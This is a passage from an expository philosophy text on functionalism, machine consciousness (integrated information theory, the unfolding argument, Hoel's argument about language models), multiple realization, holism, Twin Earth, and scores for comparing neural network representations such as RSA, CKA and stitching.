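| Third | 0 | none for the whole | none as a whole; it splits into two very simple parts |

Two well-known codes show how the choice of code can change the causes inside a counter.

| Coins so far | Ordinary binary | Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
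| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

In ordinary binary, the right-hand digit flips with every coin, whatever the other digits are. Cutting the connections from the other digits to it therefore changes nothing, so φ is zero. The third tollbooth has the same feature. In Gray code, the next right-hand digit is 1 if the other two match and 0 if they differ, and each of the other digits also depends on its neighbours.

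These systems share a machine table as well as inputs and outputs. In every version, a coin leads from the state for three coins to the state for four. A functionalist who defines states by that table must say that all three tollbooths are in the same states. The causal roles of single units differ, however. If an experimenter flips the right-hand digit at a count of 0, the binary counter and the Gray counter both move to their state for 1, but flipping the middle digit moves the binary counter to 2 and the Gray counter to 3. Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, separates the two levels using Chalmers's distinction between a table of whole states and a description of the components that encode them.

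The tollbooths are therefore a counterexample to functionalism at only one of the two levels, and only if integrated information theory is right about experience. The theory resembles functionalism in identifying states by causes and effects that an experimenter could test by intervention. It differs in leaving out a system's effects on the outside world and in fixing the level of description by the physical units. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as an objection at the level of physical implementation, below the level of algorithms.

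A network whose signals flow only forward always has a φ of zero, and such a network can reproduce the behaviour of any system with discrete states and feedback. Albantakis and colleagues infer from this that a computer could in principle do everything a conscious human does while experiencing nothing, or nothing like what we experience.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, turned the same fact against the theory. A recurrent network uses one set of units again at every step. To unfold it, an engineer builds a separate copy of those units for each step and connects each copy to the next, so that signals only move forward. A recurrent network that reads five digits becomes a chain of five copies, which gives the same answer without any feedback. The argument has four premises:

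- Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or do.
- For any recurrent network, some network without feedback has the same inputs and outputs.
- Two systems with the same inputs and outputs make the same reports, so only a look inside can distinguish them.
- Scientists may not treat a feature of the inside as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to discover which features matter.

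If consciousness requires feedback, a network without feedback is not conscious, even if its reports match a conscious network's in every detail. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories with this requirement are either false or outside science. These include recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the brain, and integrated information theory. They contrast both with theories that explain consciousness by what the brain does, such as making information widely available.

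The unfolding argument needs only input-output equivalence. An unfolded network made of copies shares more than that with the original, because its third copy holds the same activations the original held at its third step, and changing them has the same effect on the answer. But other networks without feedback could give the same outputs with no matching inner states. A functionalist has no more reason than Tononi to say that all these networks have the same mind.

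Defenders of integrated information theory reject the fourth premise. In one reply, summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they argue that it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being, and they accuse Doerig and colleagues of assuming a behaviourist and functionalist outlook. Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that we can validate a theory only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. On this view, researchers first identify which brain processes go with experience in people, then apply the result to machines, however the machines behave. Such inferences are normal in science, but they are less secure the more a machine differs from a brain.

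Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that the theory disconnects experience from everything measurable. They argue that if the same reports can occur without experience, experience has no power to produce them, and we can't trust reports, including those on which the theory's axioms rest. This goes too far, because an actor can scream just as someone in pain does, and it doesn't follow that pain never causes screaming. Experience could cause reports in people while something else causes them in an unfolded network. But the reply does show that a defender of the theory could never determine from reports alone which kind of system she was dealing with.

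### Hoel's argument about language models

Erik Hoel and Johannes Kleiner extended the unfolding argument to theories of consciousness in general. They distinguish a theory's *prediction* about a system's experience, based on the system's inner workings, from a scientist's *inference*, based on reports and behaviour. If another system behaves identically but works differently, the inference is the same for both, so a theory that makes different predictions about them is wrong about one of them. But if a theory's predictions can never differ from the inferences, no experiment could refute it. Hoel calls such a theory trivial and gives behaviourism as his example.

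In December 2025, *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) used this dilemma to argue that large language models are not conscious. Hoel first shows that theories based on algorithms face the dilemma too. For any computable function there is a shortest program that computes it, even if nobody can identify that program. Let N be the program a system actually runs. A theory that makes different predictions for N and the shortest program is false, because the two programs' outputs match. A theory that makes the same prediction for every program with those outputs does not depend on how N works, and Hoel concludes that it is trivial.

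A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it computes a fixed function from text to probabilities for the next word. A simple network without feedback, or a gigantic table that lists a response to every possible text, could take its place. Hoel thinks that no serious theory could count the table as conscious. His argument can be set out as follows:

- Any theory that counts a language model as conscious is either false, because of a substitute such as the table, or trivial.
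- If a system is conscious, some theory that is neither false nor trivial counts it as conscious.
- Therefore language models are not conscious.

Hoel exempts human beings because they go on learning, and a fixed network cannot stand in for one whose connections keep changing. He proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, so his argument does not rule out conscious machines, and a language model that kept learning might be exempt too. The exemption is open to question, though, because a table that listed a response to every possible history of inputs would also match a learner's outputs, at least over a life of limited length.

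Functionalists can reject the first premise, because a table and a language model share only their inputs and outputs. In 1981 Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its replies, and he argued that it would have no intelligence. Someone who agrees with him expects the table and the model to differ in mind. She will reject the scientist's inference from the table's behaviour rather than her own theory about the model. Hoel can ask how she would test this, and her answer has to resemble the one defenders of integrated information theory gave.

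Ganesh had already given Kleiner and Hoel a different answer. He argues that substituting one network for another cannot falsify theories that base their predictions only on abstract functional states, like those in a machine table, because networks with the same inputs and outputs also have matching functional states. The two-state and four-state drinks machines are a counterexample unless the theory may merge states, for example by counting "S1 or S3" as one state. If it may merge any states that lead to the same later outputs, inputs and outputs alone determine the functional states, and Hoel's charge of triviality applies to the theory.

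That charge is hasty. Suppose a theory holds that a system is conscious only if its outputs can depend on inputs from at least a minute earlier. The theory's predictions depend entirely on inputs and outputs, but they could still conflict with what a scientist infers from a machine that claims to be conscious and forgets everything after ten seconds. The second premise is also doubtful. Some facts about consciousness might be untestable, in which case the lack of a good theory is a reason to be agnostic about them rather than to deny them.

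Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat the right level of description as an open question. They distinguish five levels, from behaviour and computation through inner causal structure to the organism and its environment, and combine a person's confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. Their illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and much of that spread comes from disagreement about which level matters. They warn against reading these figures as an empirical range, because they stipulated both the readings of the evidence and the confidence in each level.

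## How alike must two minds be to share a mental state?

As with the two calculators, whether two states share a causal role depends on how finely we describe them. Philosophers call this level of detail the grain of a description. If the grain is very coarse, almost any two animals share a mental state, and if it is very fine, no two people do.

### Comparing brains and minds at one grain

Putnam's argument from multiple realization assumes that octopuses and humans can both be hungry although their brains differ. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, objected that philosophers had described hunger and brains at different grains: hunger so broadly that an octopus and a person both count as hungry, and brains so finely that hardly any two brain states count as the same. If we describe both broadly, activity in corresponding brain areas should count as the same,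 just as the hunger does. If we describe both finely, the hunger differs too, because octopuses look for different food from humans and in different ways. Either way, hunger is no longer a case of multiple realization. The longer version of the article, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), adds that philosophers had overlooked the purposes for which scientists classify brain states and psychological states.

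Bechtel and Mundale took their evidence from the way neuroscientists map brains. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into numbered areas by their cell types and the thickness of their layers. He compared 55 species of mammals and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Neuroscientists still study vision in macaques to understand human vision. Researchers who scan human brains usually average the results from several people. If people's brains performed the same task in very different places, averaging would blur the results, but clear patterns often remain.

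This evidence covers mammals, which are much more closely related to one another than to octopuses. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that similar traits are relevant evidence only if they evolved separately (homoplasious traits), rather than being inherited from a common ancestor (homologous traits). Macaques and humans may have similar visual areas simply because both inherited them, which does not show that vision requires such areas. The similar eyes of octopuses and mammals are better evidence against multiple realization because they evolved separately.

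Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), also set a stricter standard for what counts as multiple realization. In an earlier example of Shapiro's, two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. A corkscrew with two levers and one that the user pulls are different realizations, because they remove the cork in different ways. Polger and Shapiro argue that few of the usual psychological examples meet this standard. Carrie Figdor notes a related complaint, that philosophers still rely largely on intuition and analogy when they claim that existing animals realize mental states in different ways.

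Functionalists can accept much of this evidence and still reject the demand that mental states and brain states be described at a single grain. The claim that hunger has several realizations means that one coarse pattern holds despite differences that a finer description reveals, so it has to involve two grains. It is also unclear what a single grain would be, since there is no common scale for comparing the coarseness of "hungry" with that of "active in this brain area".

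The calculators show why someone might need both grains. Described coarsely enough to cover both machines, each stores a digit by switching on some of its cells. A repairer can't use that description to predict what happens when a fault switches on one more cell. In the binary calculator, a stored 6, 0110, may become a 7, 0111. In the decimal calculator, two cells in one ring would be on, which represents no digit. The repairer needs the finer description, but someone who wants to know why both machines display 12 after adding 7 and 5 does not. The calculators also meet Polger and Shapiro's standard, because their different codes affect how they add.

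This is a good answer for calculators, because arithmetic specifies exactly what they have in common. For octopuses and people, how good it is depends on how many generalizations about hunger are true of both. If the only one is that hungry animals look for food, calling both hungry explains very little. Bechtel and Mundale do not think functionalism depends on the outcome, because even if each mental state matched activity in one brain area, neuroscientists would still need to know what an area does to identify it.

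### What if every link counts?

The grain of a causal role also depends on how many of a state's links it includes. Suppose a second drinks machine follows Block's table except that when someone inserts a dime in S2, it gives her a drink but no change. A coin inserted in S1 has the same immediate result in both machines. But the definition of S1 contains the whole table, so strictly speaking the second machine is never in S1, even when no customer is owed a drink or change.

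People differ in much more than one entry. According to semantic holism, the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all her others. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, give the example that what someone means by "That's a dog" would depend on what she means by "That's a lightbulb". Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore examined the view in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). The argument that makes it a problem for functionalists runs:

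- The content of a belief depends on its causal and inferential links to other beliefs.
- No principled line separates the links that fix its content from those that merely reflect what someone happens to believe.
- Therefore all the links help to fix its content.
- Any two people have some different beliefs, and therefore some different links.
- Therefore no two people share any belief.

This conclusion is hard to accept because it implies that a child who learned one new fact about dogs would replace all her beliefs with new ones. Two chemists who argued about phlogiston would not contradict each other, because neither would deny what the other asserted. Fodor and Lepore thought holism would make communication, language learning and psychological explanation impossible, and rejected the premise that content depends on links to other beliefs.

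The second premise comes from W. V. Quine, who argued in 1951 that nobody had found a principled way to separate analytic sentences from the rest. An analytic sentence, such as "Bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of its meaning alone. If philosophers could make this distinction, they could say that only the links corresponding to analytic sentences fix a belief's content.

Holism is more of a problem for explaining what a belief is about than for explaining what makes a state a belief rather than some other state. People who want something normally try to do what they believe is necessary to get it. This generalization holds whatever they want and whatever they believe is necessary, so it helps to define wanting and believing without mentioning anyone's particular beliefs. It can be true of two people who disagree about almost everything. Holism becomes a problem when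 functionalists also use causal roles to explain what makes a belief a belief about dogs.

### Ways to share a belief

A functionalist can define a state by only some of its links. If the definition of S1 leaves out the rule about change, both drinks machines have a state that satisfies it. Lewis's analytic functionalism similarly counts only platitudes that everyone knows. But it is hard to say which links to keep for a particular belief. Someone who thinks that whales are fish still seems to have beliefs about whales, so even a basic mistake need not stop people from having beliefs about the same thing. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, ask why anyone should define "mother" in terms of "parent" instead of the other way round. A functionalist can answer that the purpose of a comparison determines which links count, just as it determines the grain. This works in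 practice, but whether two people share a belief then depends partly on why someone is comparing them.

Fodor's own solution was to define content without roles. On his view, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it in the right way, whatever else the thinker believes about dogs. One difficulty is that a fox at dusk may also make someone think "dog". Fodor replied that foxes cause the thought only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. Another difficulty is that two beliefs can be about the same thing and still differ. Someone may believe that the evening star is a planet and doubt that the morning star is, although both are Venus. The natural way to distinguish these beliefs is by their links to other beliefs, but then we again have to decide which links count.

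Many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept that people never have exactly the same beliefs, but say that similar ones are enough. A holist who takes this view can still define complete sameness as a match in every link, even though she denies that it ever happens.

Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity cannot replace sameness in a theory of meaning. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it does not make the sentence true. Similarity is also a problem in explanations of behaviour. Zircons look like diamonds, but many people who want a diamond would refuse a zircon. To predict what such a person will do, we need to know that she wants a diamond, not just something similar to one.

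Small differences also accumulate. Suppose 21 people stand in a row, and a certain belief has 100 links in each of them. If each person shares 95 of the links with the next, the first and last people may share none. So if sharing 95 links makes two beliefs similar, every neighbouring pair has similar beliefs, but the people at the two ends may not.

These objections show that similarity cannot simply replace sameness. They are less damaging if psychologists specify the kind of similarity they mean. Two people who disagree only about where miners find diamonds will both turn down a zircon, and a psychologist can predict this from the beliefs they share about a diamond's value. But Fodor and Lepore are right that any two things are similar in some respect, and that it can matter which respect it is.

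### How could different networks share a space?

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed measuring the similarity by distance. We can treat a pattern of activation in a layer of a neural network as a point in a space, with the activation of each unit as one coordinate. On Churchland's proposal, the closer two points are, the more similar their contents. In a network that recognizes faces, for example, similar faces would produce nearby points.

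In their 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the same space. They argued that the spaces would need the same dimensions, so comparing two people's concepts would first require knowing that the dimensions had the same meanings, which raises the problem of sameness of meaning again. For neural networks, the question is how to compare points in a space of three units with points in a space of ten.

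Laakso and Cottrell answered that we can compare the distances between points without matching the dimensions. An invented example with three colours shows how this works.

| | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Purple | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) |
| Green | (0, 4) | (1, 1, 9) |
| Distance from red to purple | 3 | 6 |
| Distance from red to green | 4 | 8 |
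| Distance from purple to green | 5 | 10 |

No unit in one network matches a unit in the other, but every distance in the larger network is twice the corresponding distance in the smaller one. Laakso and Cottrell measure this agreement by correlating the two sets of distances. The correlation is 1 when the two sets rise together in a straight line, as they do here, and around 0 when one set does not help predict the other. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or enlarging the whole arrangement of points does not change the result.

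### Networks that sort colours

Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. This gives 196,251 distances to compare, one for each pair of samples. They described each sample by how strongly it reflected light at twelve wavelengths, and encoded this information in four ways for different networks. They likened the four encodings to the sense organs of different species.

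| Encoding | Input for each sample | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | twelve readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | each reading as an eight-digit binary number | 96 |
| Gaussian | each reading as a bump of activity across five units | 60 |
| Sequential | the sample's three-digit position in the list | 3 |

The sequential encoding contained no readings of light, but it still gave the networks some information about colour because it listed all the reds first, then the yellows, and so on.

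For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. The hidden-layer distances of networks with the same encoding correlated at more than 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential encoding.

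Some of the similarity between "species" was already present in the inputs, which makes it less surprising. Distances between the samples in the real and Gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1, and each correlated with the binary encoding at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a real encoding with all 61 original readings and a version of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. The hidden layers had not just copied their inputs, since hidden-layer distances correlated with input distances at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. But the correlation between networks with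 different encodings fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained these networks for less time.

The experiments show that networks with different numbers of units can arrange the same inputs in almost the same way. They provide weaker evidence that networks with very different senses can do so too. Laakso and Cottrell published a longer article on the method in 2000. Churchland called their work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

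### What the distances leave open

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused neural dimensions with semantic ones. Each dimension of a neural space is a neuron, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property that people use to classify things, such as weight or softness. Matching two neural spaces does not show that their points have the same contents. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences two people can have before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar.

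Laakso and Cottrell's experiments do not answer this question. Holism is a problem when people disagree, but they trained every network to give the same five labels to the same samples, varying only the inputs and the number of units. A closer test would compare a network trained to use five colour words with one trained to use six, or with one trained to label some of the greens blue. Even then, someone would have to decide whether a correlation of 0.9, or of 0.3, is enough for two networks to share a concept.

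Part of Fodor and Lepore's reply does not apply to Laakso and Cottrell's method. Fodor and Lepore interpret Churchland as placing a smaller set of neurons inside a larger one, and they object that a person who thinks of rocks as heavy and hard might not share a concept with someone who also thinks of them as alive. Laakso and Cottrell's method compares all the distances in the two spaces instead of placing one space inside the other, so an extra dimension that moved rocks closer to animals would lower the correlation.

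In another, more serious example of theirs, a certain state of a group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep their connections to one another, this state might no longer cause flight, because that depends on what the other neurons do. The distances between the group's states could be exactly the same in both brains even though the states' causal roles differ.

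The distances can also differ when two networks carry the same information and give the same answers. The copying and summing networks, for example, both add two numbers. For the inputs (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the points furthest apart are those for the last two inputs in the copying network, but those for the first and last in the summing network. The two sets of distances correlate at −0.5.

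Neuroscientists now compare distances in this way to relate brain activity to computer models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini developed the method in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008) because it is hard to match a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons have led researchers to mistaken conclusions about mechanisms.

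Laakso and Cottrell also use information from outside the networks. To compare distances, they pair the points that the same colour sample produced in each network. Without knowing which sample produced each point, they could not tell which distance in one network to compare with which distance in the other. They therefore assume that both networks are responding to the same things.

### Twin Earth

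Two systems can match completely on the inside and respond to different things. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. In 1750, before chemists knew what water was made of, a man on Earth called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth were alike in every inner respect. Both said that water quenches thirst. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, so what a word means does not depend only on what is in the speaker's head. (Human bodies consist largely of water, so the two men could not really have been exactly alike. Putnam also gave an example in which aluminium and molybdenum change places, which mostly avoids this problem.)

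In 1979, Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts and argued that their content depends partly on how other speakers use words. In his example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge imagined a community in which people also use the word "arthritis" for a disease of the thigh. An exact duplicate of the man raised there would have a different belief, which could be true.

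Some philosophers reply that the two Oscars do share a belief, perhaps that the clear liquid in rivers quenches thirst. A functionalist can allow for both views by distinguishing two kinds of causal role. A narrow role includes only sensory stimulation, other inner states and bodily movements, so Oscar's state has the same narrow role as his double's. A wide role also includes the things in the environment that cause the stimulation and that the movements affect. H₂O causes Oscar's beliefs about water, and they lead him to drink H₂O, so his state and his double's have different wide roles.

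We seem to need only narrow roles to explain why people move as they do. If Anna and Ben each think "A car is about to hit me", their thoughts are about different people, but both jump out of the way. Wide roles matter when we ask whether a belief is true or why an action succeeds. Oscar's belief that he is drinking water is true because there is H₂O in his glass. If the glass held XYZ instead, Oscar would make the same movements, but his belief would be false.

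Whether two systems share a state can depend on which kind of role we compare. A narrow role describes inputs as they arrive at the senses. One of Laakso and Cottrell's networks receives 12 numbers and another receives 96, so their hidden states cannot have the same narrow role, even if the distances between states are similar in both networks. If we instead describe the inputs as red and green samples, both networks can have a state that is caused by red samples and produces the label "red". Functionalists who want to compare octopuses with people need a similar description, because the two have different nerves in their skin but can encounter the same sharp rock.

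Two exact copies of a network can also differ in their wide roles. Suppose an engineer connects one copy of a colour network to a light sensor and another to a microphone that measures the strength of sound at twelve pitches. If both devices happen to produce the same twelve numbers, the hidden states and their narrow roles match exactly. But one network is sorting colours and the other is sorting sounds, and nobody could discover this difference by examining the weights and activations.

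To use wide roles, researchers also have to decide which environment counts. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth while he was asleep, his first thoughts about water the next morning would presumably still be about H₂O. After he had drunk XYZ for thirty years, this would be much less clear. Similarly, if an engineer trained a network on colours and has just connected it to a microphone, the wide role of its state for "red" depends on whether we count its training or only its current inputs.

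## Which comparisons of neural networks measure form, and which measure function?

Machine-learning researchers have dozens of scores for comparing two networks. Some compare outputs, some compare hidden activations, and others test whether one network can use another's activations. Two networks can match perfectly on one score and poorly on another, because every score ignores some differences.

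### Same outputs, different geometry

The copying network, which adds two numbers, shows how this can happen. Its first weight matrix, W₁, is the identity, so the hidden activations equal the inputs, and its second, W₂ = [1 1], adds them. Let Q be the change of coordinates that doubles the first hidden activation and halves the second. Replacing W₁ with Q and W₂ with [½ 2] gives a rescaled network with the same outputs.

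| | Copying network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Hidden state for input (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, ½) |
| Outputs | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Inner products | [[1, 1], [1, 2]] | [[4, 4], [4, 4.25]] |

The inner product of two hidden states is the sum of the products of their matching activations. A table of inner products determines the states' lengths and the angles between them. The angle between the two hidden states is 45 degrees in the copying network and about 14 degrees in the rescaled one.

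Two networks can also have the same hidden states but different outputs. A subtracting network with the copying network's hidden states and W₂ = [1 −1] outputs 1 and 0.

### What the main scores compare

Two inputs have only one distance between them, which is too few for most scores, so we add a third input, (0, 1). The copying and rescaled networks both output 1 for this input, and the subtracting network outputs −1.

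**Output agreement** is the share of inputs for which two networks give the same answer. It can be misleading when both networks are accurate. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, as a formula in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues implies. They may also agree only because the inputs are easy, and disagree about unusual ones.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** measures the distances between hidden states within each network, then correlates the two sets of distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did. The three distances are 1, 1 and 1.41 in the copying network and 0.5, 2 and 2.06 in the rescaled one, which gives a correlation of 0.53.

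**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares how each network relates the inputs to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Let X be the table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the other network. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the most common version of the score is

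CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. YᵀX has one entry for every pair of units, one from each network, and the entry is far from zero when the two activations vary together across the inputs. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Comparing the two networks' tables of inner products gives the same result, so CKA, like RSA, does not require matching individual units. For the copying and rescaled networks, CKA is 2.36 / (1.05 × 2.71), or about 0.83.

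**Nearest-neighbour overlap** compares only the inputs that each network represents as most similar to a given input. Suppose one network's three nearest neighbours for a picture of a fox are pictures of a dog, a wolf and a cat, and another's are a dog, a wolf and a bear. Two pictures are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The final score is the average over all inputs.

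**Linear prediction** finds the linear formula that best predicts one network's activations from the other's. The score, R², is the fraction of the variation the formula explains. Every activation in the rescaled network is a fixed multiple of an activation in the copying network, so R² is 1 in both directions.

**Stitching**, introduced by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls the first network the source and the second the receiver. Researchers keep the weights of both networks fixed and train only a small layer between them. The score is how much worse the stitched network performs than the receiver alone. A stitching layer that doubles one activation and halves the other lets the rescaled network's output unit use the copying network's hidden states without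 any loss of performance.

| Score | Copying and rescaled networks | Copying and subtracting networks |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 3 of 3 inputs | 1 of 3 inputs |
| RSA, using distances | 0.53 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.83 | 1 |
| Linear prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from stitching | none | none |

RSA and CKA measure representational form, so they distinguish the first pair but not the second. Output agreement does the opposite. Linear prediction and stitching distinguish neither pair, because all three hidden layers contain the same information in a form that a linear layer can use.

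### Which differences should a score ignore?

The next table shows which changes to the coordinates of a hidden layer leave each score the same. In each case, the following layer's weights compensate for the change, as they do in the rescaled network. The table also includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the weighted sums of units in each network that correlate most strongly.

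| Score | Reordering units | Rotation or reflection | Enlarging everything equally | Shifting every point equally | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | same | same | same | same | same |
| RSA, using distances | same | same | same | same | can change |
| CKA, linear version | same | same | same | same | can change |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | same | same | same | can change | can change |
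| Linear prediction | same | same | same | same | same only for the predicting network |
| CCA | same | same | same | same | same |
| Stitching, with any linear layer and shift | same | same | same | same | same |

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that RSA and CKA ignore rotation only if the measure they use to compare two inputs does. Rotation doesn't change distances, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues' original version of RSA instead correlates the activation patterns for two inputs, and a rotation can change that correlation.

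Each "same" in the table reflects a decision to ignore a certain difference. In most networks the numbering of the units is arbitrary, so a score should ignore reordering. But a score that ignores rotation can miss important differences. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis runs between a pair of opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating the points would mix up these meanings.

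The main dispute is about the last column. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a score should ignore every invertible linear change, because the next layer can undo it without altering what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues proved in reply that such a score can become useless. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. An invertible linear change can then turn these activations into those of any other layer of the same size that meets the same condition. The score therefore has to treat the two layers as the same, whatever the networks have learned. This is a practical problem because some networks have layers with more units than there are training examples.

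The proof resembles Newman's objection to structural realism. If every invertible linear change counts as harmless, all sufficiently wide layers can have the same structure, just as any four objects can if every list of pairs counts as a relation.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the size of a variation matters. Networks trained from different random weights tend to share the directions in which their activations vary most, and an arbitrary linear change alters how training proceeds. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalization, a common operation that rescales each unit's activations. This is an invertible linear change, yet it alters a network's behaviour. Raghu's argument still holds when the next layer compensates exactly for the change, but a score computed from activations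 alone cannot show whether this happens.

Scores based on distances have the opposite weakness. Suppose one hidden unit is always 100 or −100, another is always 1 or −1, the two vary independently, and the output depends only on the second. If another network has the same first unit but a random second one, the CKA between the two networks is above 0.999 when there are many inputs, even though the other network has lost everything the task requires. Klabunde and colleagues compared the results of many published tests of these scores and found that no score was generally the best. We should expect this if different tests favor scores that are sensitive to different kinds of structure.

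### Can one network use another's hidden states?

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argued that stitching concentrates on the structure a task needs. Adding 1,000 random units to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. Stitching results are also easier to interpret. A loss of 3% means that replacing the receiver's early layers lowers its accuracy by 3%, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 has no clear meaning. In their experiments, networks that differed only in their random starting weights lost at most about 3% accuracy when stitched, although CKA between them could be close to 0.

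The stitching layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. Accuracy fell sharply, especially when they used many untrained layers. Researchers can also restrict the stitching layer to reordering units or to rotation, so that the comparison ignores only differences of that kind.

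A simple stitching layer can still give misleading results. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) worked with small image networks and found that accuracy stayed high when they connected a late layer of the source to a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suggest that the stitching layer had found activations that differed from those the receiver normally gets but happened to lead to the right answers.

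Stitching can also hide that two networks rely on different evidence. Suppose every 3 in a set of training pictures is red and every 8 is green. One network learns to recognize the shapes and another the colours. A stitching layer trained to produce correct labels can turn the first network's response to the shape of a 3 into whatever makes the second network answer "3". Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, report that Smith and colleagues showed that networks trained to use different visual cues can be stitched together in this way.

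One alternative is direct matching, which trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead of the right answers. This can be too strict, because it penalizes differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore. Athanasiadis and colleagues propose replacing each training picture with an artificial one, made by adjusting random noise until the source network's activations at the stitching point are almost the same as for the original. They then train the stitching layer on these pictures, with the receiver's own responses as the target.

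In the example, an artificial picture that the shape network classifies as a 3 could be any colour. The colour network responds to that colour, but the stitching layer receives no information about it, so the layer cannot learn to reproduce the colour network's responses. When Athanasiadis and colleagues tested stitching layers trained in this way on ordinary pictures, networks that used different information no longer looked so similar. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs also no longer looked so similar to networks without that training. The tests had no independent measure of the right answer, so Athanasiadis and colleagues had to rely on cases where it seemed obvious.

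### When does a task determine the geometry?

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much the hidden states of a linear network with one hidden layer can vary while the network still solves a task. They divided the networks with the lowest possible error on the training data into four families, some of which overlap. In the table, H stands for all the hidden activations on the training inputs.

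| Family | What is as small as possible, besides the training error | Inner products between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing else | almost any |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall calculation | almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

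Least-squares solutions can differ in geometry because W₂W₁ stays the same under any change of coordinates that the next layer undoes. Minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions allow only rotations and reflections, which preserve every inner product, but the two families generally have different geometries. In a task where networks learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, the minimum representation-norm solutions represented items more similarly the closer they were in the hierarchy. The minimum weight-norm solutions also reflected similarities among the inputs.

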